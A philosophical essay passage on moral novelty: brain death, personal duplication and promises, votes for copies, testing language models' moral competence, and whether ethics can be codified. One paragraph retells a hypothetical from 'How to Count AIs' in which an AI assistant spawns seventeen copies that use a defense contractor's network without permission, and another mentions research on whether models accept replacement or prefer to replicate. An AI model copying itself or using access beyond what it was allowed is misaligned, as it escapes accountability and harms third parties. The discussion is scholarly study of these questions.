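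In 1981, a US presidential commission gave a fuller justification, arguing that the brain integrates the body and that without it the body soon becomes a disintegrating collection of organs. The commission proposed a model law, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, under which a person is dead when either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly ceased. But by the 1990s doctors knew that the bodies of some brain-dead patients did not fall apart as predicted. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary in the *Hastings Center Report*, notes that biological life can continue for years after the diagnosis. It argues that this discovery led the commissioners revising the Act to disagree so much that they gave up in 2023.

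Hospitals have kept using the criterion anyway. De Georgia cites a survey in which most neurologists had no consistent rationale for accepting brain death as death. A community can evidently agree on how to handle a new kind of case without agreeing on the reasons for it.

Communities also settled the question differently. British doctors decided in 1976 that the death of the brainstem was enough, so a patient with some remaining activity in the cortex could be dead in Britain and alive in the United States. In Japan, where a surgeon faced accusations of murder after a heart transplant in 1968, brain death became legally valid only in October 1997, according to DRZE's *Legal regulations in Japan*. Many Japanese people believed that a human being is dead only when the heart and lungs have stopped. The Japanese had the same machines and could read the Harvard report, so lack of information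 does not explain the delay.

Brain death is still disputed even in the United States. In 2026 the parents of Annelise Camp, a two-year-old found unconscious in a hotel pool, sued a Houston hospital to stop it from testing her for brain death. The law professor Thomas Mayo said that no Texas court appeared to have ruled on whether such tests are legal, according to WTOP News' *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny* (2026). A judge granted the parents a temporary injunction. Annelise died that summer after her breathing tubes were removed, according to AP's *A 2-year-old at the center of a Texas brain-death dispute is taken* (2026).

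The older criterion for death, the loss of circulation, is now disputed too. In normothermic regional perfusion, doctors wait until a donor's circulation has stopped, declare the donor dead, and minutes later use a pump to restore blood flow to the organs. They clamp the vessels leading to the head so that the brain does not revive. Under the first national US policy on the procedure, which takes effect on December 6, 2026, surgeons are to cut holes in those vessels too, according to NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026). The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross objects that the organs come from people "who are no longer dead." Ross argues that being dead by the circulatory criterion means that nobody is going to try to restart the circulation. If so, whether a patient is dead depends partly on what the doctors plan to do next, which hardly mattered before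 they had the pump.

### When one person becomes two

The Harvard committee had only one criterion to change, but copying a person would disturb many parts of moral practice at once. Suppose that Shriya, the artificial person with the yearly backup, never has her parachuting accident. Instead, when she goes in for a backup, a clerk mistakenly puts the new copy into a second body and wakes it up. Shriya A, in the old body, and Shriya B, in the new one, both remember going in for the appointment and expect to go home.

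The best-known discussion of such cases is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines that his body is fatally injured and that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into the body of one of his two identical brothers. Each of the people who wake up has his character and seems to remember his life. If only one transplant had worked, Parfit thinks, he would have survived it, since people have survived with half a brain. It would be odd if he died because the other one worked too. Yet he can't be both people:

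If Left = Parfit and Right = Parfit, then Left = Right.

Left and Right are in different beds and may soon have different experiences, so they are two people. Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is psychological continuity rather than identity. Psychological continuity consists of the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person from one day to the next. These chains can lead to two people at once, so Parfit thinks that someone facing division should regard it as about as good as ordinary survival.

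If this is right, Shriya had no reason to dread the clerk's mistake as she would dread death. But that doesn't settle which of the two women owns her savings. Two successors can both be fully continuous with one person, but they can't both receive the whole of her house or her vote, so each practical question has to be answered separately.

**Promises.** Suppose that in February Shriya promised to give some lectures, repay a loan of a hundred dollars and keep a friend's secret.

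Both women clearly must keep the secret, or copying would be a way to escape a confidence. But the lender is owed only a hundred dollars in total, so the loan could be treated like a joint debt in law, where the creditor may pursue either debtor but can collect only once. The lectures could work the same way if the audience doesn't mind which Shriya comes. Fabulich's argument that a promise binds duplicates equally therefore seems right about who is bound, but it doesn't settle what each of them has to do. It is least helpful with a promise such as a marriage vow, since Shriya's husband agreed to share his life with one woman.

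**The house.** If Shriya A keeps everything, Shriya B is destitute from her first morning, though she vividly remembers paying the mortgage. If they split it, Shriya A loses half her house because of a clerk's mistake. Companies that divide in two usually agree beforehand how to share their assets and debts, and people who chose to copy themselves could do the same, but neither Shriya had the chance. The backup company probably ought to buy the second house. This is an ordinary judgment about negligence, which suggests that familiar moral ideas can still help in such cases, though they would help less if no one were to blame.

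**Punishment.** Suppose that Shriya embezzled money in January. Both women remember planning it, and they are equally sorry. Jailing both imposes two sentences for one crime, while jailing only Shriya A would let any thief escape by making a copy and leaving the original to serve the sentence. The purposes of punishment normally apply to the same person, but here they give different results. The victim needs repaying only once, while protecting the public from a dangerous person would now mean confining two people. Parfit considers the view that a criminal deserves less punishment as the psychological connections to the earlier self weaken, but on that morning in March the connections are equally strong for both women. If Shriya B commits a crime in April, the case is much simpler, because Shriya A didn't do it.

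In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) predict that if people could make exact duplicates of themselves, constitutions would change to stop the rich from winning elections with "voting-clones." One remedy they mention is to make the creator and the copies share a single vote. Each of *n* people would then have 1/*n* of a vote, so after ten rounds of doubling, 1,024 women would share one vote. This protects other voters, but it gets harder to defend as the copies' lives diverge. Forty years later, Shriya B might have a different job, religion and circle of friends, and still have only half a vote because she was created by duplication.

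Shulman and Bostrom also cautiously endorse the principle that a being's origin makes no difference to its moral status if its functioning and conscious experience are the same. They reconcile this with restrictions on copying by asking what people would accept for themselves. If humans could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, societies would surely limit reproduction, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond for each child's needs. Similar limits on copying digital minds might therefore be acceptable. This is a sensible test of fairness, but it relies on a guess about what people would come to accept in circumstances no one has experienced.

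**Deletion.** Finally, suppose the company notices its mistake before either woman wakes up fully, and deletes Shriya B. If the two are still exactly alike, nobody loses a friend and no plan goes unfinished. On Parfit's view, Shriya A preserves most of what matters in survival. But if two streams of experience were running, one of them has stopped. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) takes this latter view of AI systems, treating each running instance as a separate subject, though it allows that instances which share information might form a larger whole. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same person.

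Killing a human being ends a stream of experience, cuts off a future, and takes someone away from other people. Because these happen together, nobody has had to decide which of them makes the act killing, much as nobody before the ventilator had to choose between the heart and the brain in defining death. Deleting Shriya B could do some of these things without the others. Deleting her a year later would also destroy memories and friendships that exist nowhere else, and there is no obvious day on which the deletion would change from routine cleanup to homicide.

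Shulman and Bostrom hope to manage such problems by reforming existing norms and institutions. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a reply to a later paper of theirs, expresses doubt that this goes far enough. It compares their approach to adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without noticing that the Declaration's entire account of what exists may not survive. The five questions above partly support each side. Joint debt and negligence apply fairly well to the two Shriyas, but "one person, one vote" does not, because it depends on a way of counting people that copying makes optional.

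### Wilkes's objection

Kathleen Wilkes, in *Real People* (1988), rejects an assumption behind all of this, that verdicts about the two Shriyas are worth having. *Reconsidering a transplant* (Beck 2016) quotes a passage in which she considers a world where people split like amoebas. She asks how often it happens, whether anyone can predict or prevent it, whether the society has marriage, whether pregnant women are forbidden to split, and how universities cope if they double in size every few days. Without answers, "the entire background here is incomprehensible," and nothing supports a confident verdict about who is who.

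*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* examines whether cognitive bias distorts people's judgments about such cases. Wilkes's objection would apply even to a perfectly unbiased judge, because the story doesn't contain the information she asks for.

Simon Beck replies that Wilkes has mistaken "us for them." He says a thought experiment is meant to show what we, with our present concepts, say about people who split, not what those living among them would say, and we can often answer readily. Beck adds that the cases needn't be so wild. A single transplant in a world otherwise like ours is enough to test whether being the same person requires being the same organism. A thought experiment meant to refute a theory also doesn't need much detail, since one clear counterexample is enough.

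Nils-Frederic Wagner, whom Beck is answering, thinks this separates the concept of a person too sharply from the practices around it. In a world of frequent splitting, your split sister might also be married to your husband, and your split brother might be allowed to sit your exam. Wagner argues that we can't work out what *we* think about such people until we know how they fit into social life. Marya Schechtman goes further and suggests that beings who regularly doubled would probably not be persons. Beck calls this hyperbole and points out that readers easily follow stories about a single transplant.

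Beck's reply succeeds for its purpose, which is to find out what our present concept of a person commits us to. It helps less with the questions about the house and the votes, which concern how people should live together once copying happens. Beck concedes, in agreement with Wilkes, that nobody can speak with authority about how practices and concepts would change in radically different circumstances.

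The history of brain death also supports Wilkes's insistence on asking "how often?" The Arkansas court could dismiss the Smith case as a curiosity, but by 1967 Beecher was writing that patients kept alive without working brains were "increasing in numbers over the land." A new criterion seemed necessary partly because there were so many of them. Similarly, a single duplicate might manage with improvised favors and a sympathetic judge, but a million duplicates would need a law. The same history also suggests that Wilkes's objection is not a reason to say nothing. In 1954 Schwab had to decide about a patient with hardly any background to rely on, and waiting for one would also have been a decision.

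### Copies that already exist

Copying an agent was once only imaginary, but developers can now run the same AI model on many machines at once, and the model can start further copies to help with a task. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that what looks like a single AI agent is already often an ensemble of instances based on several models. They cite Kimi K2.5, which can direct up to 100 subordinate agents.

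Arbel and colleagues tell a story set in 2030 and ask how many AI actors it contains. An AI assistant offers to speed up its user's home internet connection. The user taps "Yes," and the assistant creates seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult other companies' systems. Three months later the FBI comes to the user's home because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that authorized the connection. The assistant and its copies might be one agent, since they began as identical, or eighteen, since each had its own task and memory.

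Part of this problem is a new mixture of old considerations. Arbel and colleagues use the term *thin identity* for the link between an AI's action and a responsible human, which resembles the old question of when an employer answers for what an employee does. Their other term, *thick identity*, involves a presupposition that is missing for AI agents. To deter an AI agent directly, the law must penalize the one that misbehaved, so it must be able to tell agents apart. Human offenders can be told apart mostly by their bodies.

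Their solution is the "A-corp," a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property and be sued, and it would act only through a secure digital certificate. The AIs running it would have a strong incentive to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, because others might waste or steal the company's assets. They predict that each A-corp would, over time, start to behave like a single agent. Like the Harvard committee, they would introduce one new legal category so that the existing rules about debts, contracts and damages have something to apply to. The A-corp is still a proposal, and their prediction about incentives is untested.

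None of this requires the copies to be conscious, as Arbel and colleagues stress. Courts can therefore take up the questions about promises and punishment, as matters of contract and liability, while the question about killing stays open. *When Should We Protect AI?* proposes assuming, for systems that might be conscious, that each running instance is a separate subject with moral claims. If that were true, routine shutdowns would already raise the question about killing on an enormous scale, without people knowing it.

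There may not even be a single answer to how many minds an AI system contains. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how hard it is to decide which processes in language models belong to the same mind when one model holds many conversations at once on processors in widely separated data centers. Someone who wants to know whose interests are at stake may look for a coherent set of desires, while someone assigning blame needs to know which agent did what. These two methods could divide the same system differently. They nearly always agree about human beings, so people have rarely had to choose between them.

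Researchers have begun to ask models about such cases. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model treats an identical deployment as itself, whether it accepts being replaced by another copy, and whether it prefers to replicate. In one scenario, the model considers a proposal to copy a deployment into an environment that already has all the systems it needs, so the copy would serve no practical purpose. A person asked the same question could draw on stories and philosophy, but not on the experience of anyone who had been copied.

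## Where the two kinds of novelty come apart

A case can be new to a model, to human experience, to both or to neither. The table gives one example of each combination.

| New to the model? | New to human experience? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | A man skips his cousin's housewarming after promising to come. |
| yes | no | A man donates sperm so that his infertile son and daughter-in-law can have a child. |
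| no | yes | A woman makes copies of herself, and each copy asks for a vote. |
| yes | yes | A voter who gave one of her memories to an artificial politician wants it back. |

The first example is straightforward, since people have always broken small promises to relatives and have often complained about it in writing. The other three are less so, and the second example may be misplaced in the table.

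### A grandfather who is also the father

The sperm donation case comes from a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of one author's university, explains their distinction between moral performance (producing morally appropriate answers) and moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). A model could perform well without being competent. One obstacle to determining whether it is competent is what Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

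Well-known dilemmas are of little use here, because models' training data includes them along with the experts' answers. Haas and colleagues want "adversarial" questions, which are absent from the training data and likely to draw a model towards the wrong answer. In their example, a man donates sperm to help his son have a child. The grandfather is then the child's biological father, and the son who raises the child is the child's half-brother. (UAB Reporter mistakenly says the father becomes "his own half-brother.") This resembles incest, but nobody has sex with a relative, and the egg and sperm come from two people who are not related by blood. According to Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, the researchers argue that a model that rejects the arrangement solely as incest is probably matching patterns.

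Fertility doctors have already worked out which features matter when relatives donate eggs or sperm. *Family members as gamete donors or gestational carriers* (2024), an opinion from the ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, rates donations within a family for genetic risk and coercion. A father's donation to his son carries no genetic risk and a moderate risk of coercion, and the committee accepts donations from parents to adult children "in limited situations." A father's donation to his daughter gets the same ratings if her female partner provides the eggs, but the committee forbids it if the daughter uses her own. A model that reacted only to the words "father," "daughter" and "sperm" would treat both donations to the daughter alike.

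But a model that rejects the son's arrangement might have good reasons. Live Science's *Family Ties* describes a Dutch couple who asked a clinic for the same arrangement, and the clinic agreed after consulting the hospital's ethics committee. George Annas, a professor of health law and bioethics, called the idea "just too bizarre for the child's sake." The bioethicist Arthur Caplan thought it "ethically high-risk," because the grandfather might find it hard not to act as a parent. Neither objection is about incest, so a tester has to read a model's reasons as well as its verdict.

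A model's acceptance of the arrangement is also weak evidence of competence if the model has read about such cases. The Dutch story was in print years before the *Nature* paper. *Shifting to a model of donor conception that entails a communication agreement* had also made the crucial point that some people may regard donation within a family as incest, even without intercourse or marriage between the donor and the parents. *Unconventional combinations of prospective parents* notes that such arrangements have received far less attention than gay couples or single parents, so the case was probably rare in training text rather than absent. The case belongs in the second row of the table only for a model whose training data lack these discussions.

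The item, like the stories Kilov and colleagues published, has become less new since it appeared in print. News reports give its intended answer, and *Moral evaluations*, a set of course slides by Moore and Gottlieb, gives two versions of the story. In one, the grandfather insists on having sex with his son's wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates through a licensed clinic with everyone's consent.

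Haas and colleagues suggest varying each question by changing some details that matter morally and others that don't. In UAB Reporter's example, lying to your spouse is usually all right when you're planning a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. Such changes make a memorized answer less useful. They don't help much once a model has learned the general lesson of the sperm donation question, that donating sperm is not incest, because each new version is then just another example of a kind of case it already knows. Testers would need a question that is misleading in a different way.

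### Votes for copies, and a borrowed memory

Votes for copies are the opposite case. Nobody has counted a copy's vote, but people have discussed the problem at length. Someone from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute started *Ideas wanted*, a forum thread about democracy among "ems," human minds that run as software and can be copied. One contributor would make new copies wait to vote until they had diverged from the original, much as children wait eighteen years. Another objected that people could design copies that never diverge. A third would give an illegal copy all the property and legal rights of whoever made it. Somebody asked whether a mind running at ten times normal speed should get ten times the voting power, since a four-year government would last forty years for it. Somebody else replied that this would give the rich more power if money could buy speed.

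A model trained on such threads can describe the proposals and objections fluently, but the people who wrote them had never lived in a town where a neighbor made a hundred copies of himself the week before an election.

The fourth example extends a thread contributor's suggestion to replace elected leaders with a representative built from memories that citizens donate, such as the memory of losing a child. Suppose a bereaved mother donates that memory, comes to hate the representative's policies, and demands that it forget her child. The representative replies that it would no longer be the same person without that grief. Nobody has lived through this dispute, and probably few people, if any, have written about it. Once someone publishes the case and a developer trains a model on it, it moves up to the third row, so the fourth row consists mostly of cases nobody has thought of yet.

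### The argument that the two notions coincide

For the largest models, someone might argue that the middle two rows are empty:

1. Training data contain nearly everything that people have recorded.
2. People have recorded their moral experience.
3. So whatever is new to the model is new to human experience, and the other way round.

Let *L* be the kinds of moral case that people have lived with, *R* the kinds they have recorded, and *T* the kinds in the training data. Without the word "nearly", the first premise is that *R* ⊆ *T* (everything in *R* is also in *T*) and the second is that *L* ⊆ *R*. Together they give *L* ⊆ *T*, so a kind of case that is missing from the training data is also missing from human experience. This is only half of the conclusion, because it means that the second row of the table is empty but not that the third is. The third row would be empty only if *T* ⊆ *L*,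 meaning that training data contain only kinds of case that people have lived with, and neither premise supports that.

The first premise is roughly true of big recent models but plainly false of others, such as talkie, whose training text stops at 1930 and so lacks nearly a century of records. Even the biggest models have not been trained on private letters, sealed court files or books that nobody has scanned. These gaps matter less than they might seem to, because the argument is about kinds of case rather than individual cases. If a thousand of the missing letters describe quarrels over wills, the training text still includes plenty of other quarrels over wills.

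The second premise is weaker, because people deliberately leave some of their moral lives unrecorded. In Barnsley, in the north of England, a couple who had trouble conceiving and could not afford IVF mixed the man's sperm with his father's. They "always intended" to keep this secret, according to ITV News' *Barnsley man who mixed sperm with father's to get partner pregnant* (2024). The adults agreed that the man would count as the father and his own father as the grandfather. The story became public after the local council, which had begun care proceedings on other grounds, asked for a paternity test, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court rejects local authority application for DNA test*. The judge said that the family had created a "welfare minefield", but he refused the request because the council had no personal interest in the answer, and he left the family to decide whether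 to find out.

If the council had not gone to court, the family would have lived with this problem for years without leaving any written record for a model to read. There may be many more such families, since ASRM says nobody knows how many people ask for donations between generations or how many go ahead.

People also leave things unwritten because they seem too obvious or too minor. A friend who says "no, no, you go, it's fine" may be releasing you from a promise, or may be hoping that you'll keep it. People who know her can tell from her voice, but a transcript is the same either way. Novelists sometimes explain such moments, and a model can pick up patterns that no writer has stated, as it does with grammar. So a model may still be able to learn an unwritten practice if it leaves enough traces in what people do write, but the Barnsley family's arrangement left almost none.

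The unstated third premise is false. Votes for copies and most science fiction are counterexamples, as are the training documents developers write about situations no person has faced. For instance, Anthropic's constitution for Claude encourages the model to think afresh about what memory and continuity mean for an entity like itself.

Unlike a novel about clones, these documents are written by a few people specifically to shape what a model does. They make a situation familiar to the model, and may eventually help make it familiar to people too. If millions of people deal every day with a model that acts on its developer's view of copying, communities will start to have some experience of the issue and may decide that the developer was wrong.

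The argument is therefore nearly right about cases new to the model, but badly wrong about cases new to human experience. Cases that people have lived with but that are missing from a large current model's training data are probably uncommon, and often private. But the training data also describes many cases that nobody has lived through, and anyone can write more.

### A missing combination and a missing dimension

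The training data in the eight-case example about promises left out two combinations. In one of these *missing combinations*, a woman who has not been released from a promise breaks it to save a life. We know that she broke the promise, that she saved a life and that she had not been released, so only the verdict is unknown.

Suppose a fourth question is whether the promiser has been copied since making the promise, and the answer is "no" in every training case. Then 1,024 rules seem to fit the training data, the same number as when the fourth question was whether the promiser could not remember promising.

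That count is correct for forgetting, because a forgetful promiser is still one person, who either did what they promised or didn't. Copying also causes trouble for the other three questions. Suppose Shriya promises to give some lectures and then becomes two women, A in the original body and B in a new one. The table shows who has broken the promise under three views of how it passes to A and B.

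| Who gives the lectures? | Either can do it for both | Each must do it | Only the original body owes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | nobody | nobody | nobody |
| only A | nobody | B | nobody |
| only B | nobody | A | A |
| neither | both | both | A |

The question about release also becomes two questions, because the organizers might release A but not B. So does the question about saving a life, since A might be saving someone from a fire while B is at home. If "broken" means only that a woman doesn't give the lectures, there are now six yes-or-no facts, three for each woman. They can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, compared with eight for a copied promiser. Each combination has four possible verdicts, because A's conduct may be fine or wrong and so may B's. The number of rules that fit the training data is then 2² × 4⁶⁴ = 2¹³⁰, or about 10³⁹, instead of 1,024.

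This still leaves out differences of degree between copies. Schwitzgebel suggests in *New in Draft* that how deathlike a duplicated AI's death is may depend on the backup's age, the copy's accuracy and how much the two have changed since they separated. How strongly a promise binds a copy might depend on the same things.

Copying is a *missing dimension* of the promise data, meaning that the training cases never differ in this respect and that it changes what the other questions mean. Ten thousand more letters about ordinary promises might well include one about someone who broke a promise to save a life, but they would never show how a promise passes to two people.

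Large language models are trained on what philosophers and novelists have written about this dimension, so a model can probably explain all three views in the table but not identify which of them people live by.

### What a tester can score

The grandfather's donation is new only to the model, so testers can compare the model's answer with human judgments, including those of a professional ethics committee. They can also check whether the model mentions the facts the committee relied on, such as where the egg comes from and whether anyone pressured the donor.

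People may still disagree about a case, as the experts who commented on the Dutch couple did. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) finds that, on real-life dilemmas, models match human judgments where most people agree but fail to reproduce the spread of opinion where people disagree. The models also draw on a narrower set of values than people do. Scoring a model against the majority would hide these differences. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on testing the ethics of language models and found that most compare answers with a supposed "ground truth", even though reasonable people often disagree.

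People have not settled whether copies should have votes, so a tester has no accepted verdict to compare with the model's. A tester could ask a panel of philosophers, but their answers would be more opinions of the sort that the model has already read. Several methods can assess a model without a agreed correct answer. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's reasoning against written criteria and tests whether the model can reason within five named ethical frameworks. A tester can therefore judge how well an argument about copies applies utilitarianism without deciding whether utilitarianism is true. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring structural conditions of competence, without a human baseline and before anyone decides which values the model should have.

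*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model still picks out the same features as morally relevant after changes that should not matter. If a model gives a copy half a vote when her name is Shriya and a whole vote when it is Susan, we can tell it has made a mistake without knowing how many votes a copy should get.

Stability has two limits as a measure. First, a model that always denied copies a vote would pass. Second, testers have to decide beforehand which changes should not matter. Changing the names clearly shouldn't, but it is much harder to say whether it matters which of the two women woke up in the original body, or whether the copying was an accident. People who disagree about votes for copies often disagree about these details too, so a test that treated the original body as irrelevant would favor one side. Testers can safely use only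 changes that everyone in the dispute considers trivial, so the test will be fairly easy.

### Whether an unprecedented case has a correct verdict

A moral case may have a correct verdict even if no human has reached one. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases have correct verdicts because they disagree about what makes any moral verdict correct.

A moral realist thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. Slavery was wrong even in societies where nearly everyone accepted it, and there may already be a correct answer about votes for copies, although nobody has needed it yet. This view helps explain why people in the forum debate seem to be trying to get something right. It also means that a model could lose marks for a correct answer because its human judges were mistaken.

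Realists have trouble finding evidence about such cases because people formed their moral reactions among beings with one body each, and those reactions may be a poor guide to anything else. Realism also doesn't guarantee a single answer. Sharing one vote among the copies and making each copy wait eighteen years to vote might both be fair, just as driving on the left and driving on the right are both safe. But a rule that let a billionaire create a majority by making copies would be unjust.

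For a constructivist, a correct verdict is one that people would reach by a suitable procedure, such as agreeing on rules under fair conditions. A procedure can have a definite result before anyone carries it out, as a long multiplication does, so an unprecedented case can have a correct verdict on this view too. But copying makes it unclear who has to agree. Counting each copy as a separate person assumes much of what the discussion was supposed to decide, while including only the originals would bind the copies to rules they had no say in.

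Shulman and Bostrom worry that an agreement reflecting each side's bargaining power comes close to "might makes right" and offers little guidance to parties who want to help the weak. They also ask whether it would be objectionable to design new minds that are sure to consent. If that were acceptable, a developer could make any arrangement correct by producing enough copies of a mind that liked it. A constructivist therefore has to say which ways of forming a preference are fair, but people have no experience with manufactured preferences.

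Some constructivists think moral correctness depends on what a community actually does rather than on what people would agree on in ideal conditions. On their view, the question about votes has no correct answer yet, and will get one only if people live with copies and settle it.

Some sceptics hold that no moral verdict is ever correct. On their view novelty makes no difference, since the man who skipped the housewarming did nothing wrong either. A more limited sceptic accepts verdicts on familiar cases, because shared practice fixes what counts as breaking a promise, but argues that this practice doesn't settle the verdict when two people both fit the description "the promiser." That is quite plausible for the lectures, where all three views in the table fit everything people have ever done about promises. It is much less plausible for torture, because torturing a duplicate would be as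 wrong as torturing anyone else. If novelty ever leaves a case without a correct verdict, it does so only where the verdict depends on a false presupposition, such as that exactly one person made the promise.

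## Why ethics is said to resist codification

A care home tells its staff never to lie to residents. Every evening a woman with dementia asks when her husband, who died six years ago, is coming. When a nurse tells her he is dead, she weeps as though hearing it for the first time, and by morning she has forgotten. Many nurses would tell her he must have been held up, and the manager who wrote the rule might well agree. So the manager adds an exception for residents who won't remember the answer. A week later another resident with the same condition takes a nurse's hand and says, "Is he dead? Please don't lie to me." The exception would allow the nurse to lie to her too, but the manager thinks that would be wrong.

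If the uncodifiability thesis is true, no number of clauses the manager adds will be enough. Philosophers have several arguments for the thesis, and they don't all rule out the same thing.

### McDowell's argument from virtue

McDowell made the best-known modern case for the thesis. In steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. A virtuous person reliably recognizes what each situation requires.
2. If she worked this out by deduction, somebody could write down the general principles she deduced it from.
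3. Nobody can, because every code that people draw up meets cases in which applying it mechanically strikes them as wrong.
4. She can be consistent without such principles, because going on in the same way doesn't depend on having a formula.
5. So she knows what to do by seeing situations in a certain way, and not by applying a code.

McDowell uses kindness as his example of a virtue. A kind person acts kindly because the situation requires it, not from instinct, as a lioness does when she defends her cubs. The kind person must therefore be aware of what the situation requires. McDowell describes this awareness as a reliable sensitivity, something like perception, and counts what she learns through it as knowledge. She has to be sensitive to more than feelings, because sparing one person's feelings would sometimes violate another's rights, and someone who couldn't tell when it would is soft-hearted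 rather than kind. By the same reasoning, she must also be sensitive to everything else that may matter, so McDowell treats the virtues as one complex ability.

A person's moral judgments could all be deduced from general principles only if somebody could write down her whole outlook as such principles. A nurse, for example, would reason that nurses must tell residents the truth and that this resident has asked about her husband, and conclude that she must tell the resident he is dead. McDowell finds it quite implausible that any adult outlook could be written down this way, and follows Aristotle in holding that the best generalizations about conduct are true only "for the most part." He also cites Aristotle's discussion of equity, the correction of a law when its general wording gives the wrong result in a particular case.

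Philosophers offer surprisingly little argument for this crucial step. McDowell appeals mainly to how things should seem "to an unprejudiced eye." Others point to the record of past attempts at codification. Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism*, criticizes particularism but lists among its attractions that every attempt to codify ethics in strictly ranked rules has so far been implausible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* adds that brilliant philosophers have searched for true moral principles throughout the subject's history without reaching wide agreement, perhaps because there are none to find. But this record covers only codes short enough for one person to write and another to remember, so it is weak evidence about a code with a million clauses.

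McDowell spends much more effort on a prejudice that he thinks stops people from accepting the thesis. They feel that there must be a code, because otherwise the kind person would have no consistent policy, only a string of separate reactions. He answers with an example from Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, and then writes 1,004, 1,008, sincerely believing that he is doing the same as before. His work up to 1,000 fits the teacher's rule, but it also fits this one, where *a*(*n*) is the *n*th number in the series:

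*a*(*n*) = 2*n* if *n* ≤ 500, and 4*n* − 1,000 if *n* > 500

No finite run of correct answers shows which rule a pupil has in mind. Repeating the instruction doesn't help either, since he takes "add 2" to mean what he has been doing all along. McDowell thinks teachers are right to be confident that their pupils will write 1,002 after 1,000, but that this confidence rests on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing, not on a formula working mechanically in the pupil's head. If even arithmetic depends on that shared sense, the kind person's lack of a formula doesn't make her inconsistent.

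This removes an objection to the uncodifiability thesis but does not establish the thesis. Arithmetic also depends on the shared sense, yet it has formulas. McDowell accepts this and notes that mathematics, unlike ethics, has no hard cases in which a person has no arguments left and can only say, "But don't you see?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a related difficulty for anyone who bases the thesis on Wittgenstein alone. If no concept reduces to rules, ethics is in the same position as everything else, including logic, and a Kantian could accept a supreme moral principle that was only as secure as the basic rules of inference.

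### Ordinary cases that are new to a code

Even ordinary cases can defeat a code. McDowell's example of a virtuous act is missing a pleasant party to comfort a friend. A rule that ranked friends in trouble above parties would cover that case, but would give the wrong result if the party were a daughter's wedding and the trouble a parking ticket. He thinks nobody can rank such concerns in advance for every situation. In the original case, a good person sees that the friend's trouble is the important fact, and picking out that fact shows her outlook.

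Care home residents have always asked after dead husbands. The question is not new to human experience, and training on a few nursing forums has probably given a model many examples of it. It was new only to the manager's code, because she hadn't provided for it, and she can fix that in an afternoon by adding a clause.

A case can be new to a code in two ways. Sometimes no rule applies, as when the code doesn't mention residents' pets. A catch-all such as "otherwise, ask the manager" easily fixes that. In McDowell's cases, a rule does apply but gives a result that its author can't accept. A defender of codes might say that the manager has changed her mind, and that the old code captured her old view perfectly. She would probably answer that she never meant the rule to cover a woman who grieves afresh every night. McDowell sides with her, although he admits that the line between discovering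 what one's outlook requires and changing that outlook isn't sharp.

McDowell's claim that every code gets at least one case wrong is also easy to exaggerate. He doesn't claim that all codes get the same case wrong, which would be false because anyone can add a special clause to a code to cover that case. His claim is therefore compatible with codes that keep improving as people extend them, and with a very long code that is hardly ever wrong.

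### Reasons that change sides

Other philosophers, including Jonathan Dancy and Margaret Little, argue from *holism about reasons*, the view that a fact that counts for an act in one case may count against it, or not at all, in another. Peter Levine reports two of Dancy's examples in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*. Returning a borrowed thing is usually good, but not if you learn that the lender stole it. Telling the truth is usually good, but willingly telling a Gestapo agent even the correct time would be regrettable.

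Holists have names for the surrounding facts that affect whether, or how strongly, a consideration counts as a reason. For example, the fact that a remark is funny is normally a reason to make it. If the remark is also offensive, the offense may be a *defeater*, which leaves the humor with no force as a reason. An appreciative audience is an *enabler*, because without one the humor would be no reason to make the remark. An unduly somber mood can be an *intensifier*, because a joke is then especially welcome.

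Dancy and Little use holism to support *particularism*, which Väyrynen's *Moral Particularism* (2011) describes as a family of views that all oppose any fundamental role for moral principles. If any feature can count in favor of an act in one case and against it in another, then no principle of the form "this always counts in favor" is safe, and there seems to be nothing to build a code from.

Väyrynen, and also Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, reply that the changes may follow rules of their own. Let *s* be 1 if the lender stole the thing and 0 if not. The weight of the fact that you would be returning it could then be

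*w* = 1 − 2*s*

which is +1 for an honest lender and −1 for a thief. The reason changes sides, just as holists say it can, yet the formula is finite and anyone can apply it mechanically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a grander example. Kant arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favor of an act when its pursuit is consistent with his supreme principle of morality, and otherwise doesn't count at all.

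The length of a holist's code depends on how much the features affect one another. If each of forty yes-or-no features always counted the same way, a code would need only forty weights. If the weight of each feature depended on two of the others, the code would need four weights per feature, or 160. If every feature could affect every other in any way, it might need a separate verdict for each of the 1.1 trillion combinations. Holism is true in both of the last two cases, so it can't show by itself that ethics is uncodifiable.

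Dancy answers that if reasons are holistic, any principle that held everywhere would be a "cosmic accident" and hardly worth looking for. Generalists, who give principles a fundamental role, reply that this depends on what goodness is. If being good were the same thing as being a pleasure without malice, it would be no accident that malice always cancelled the value of pleasure.

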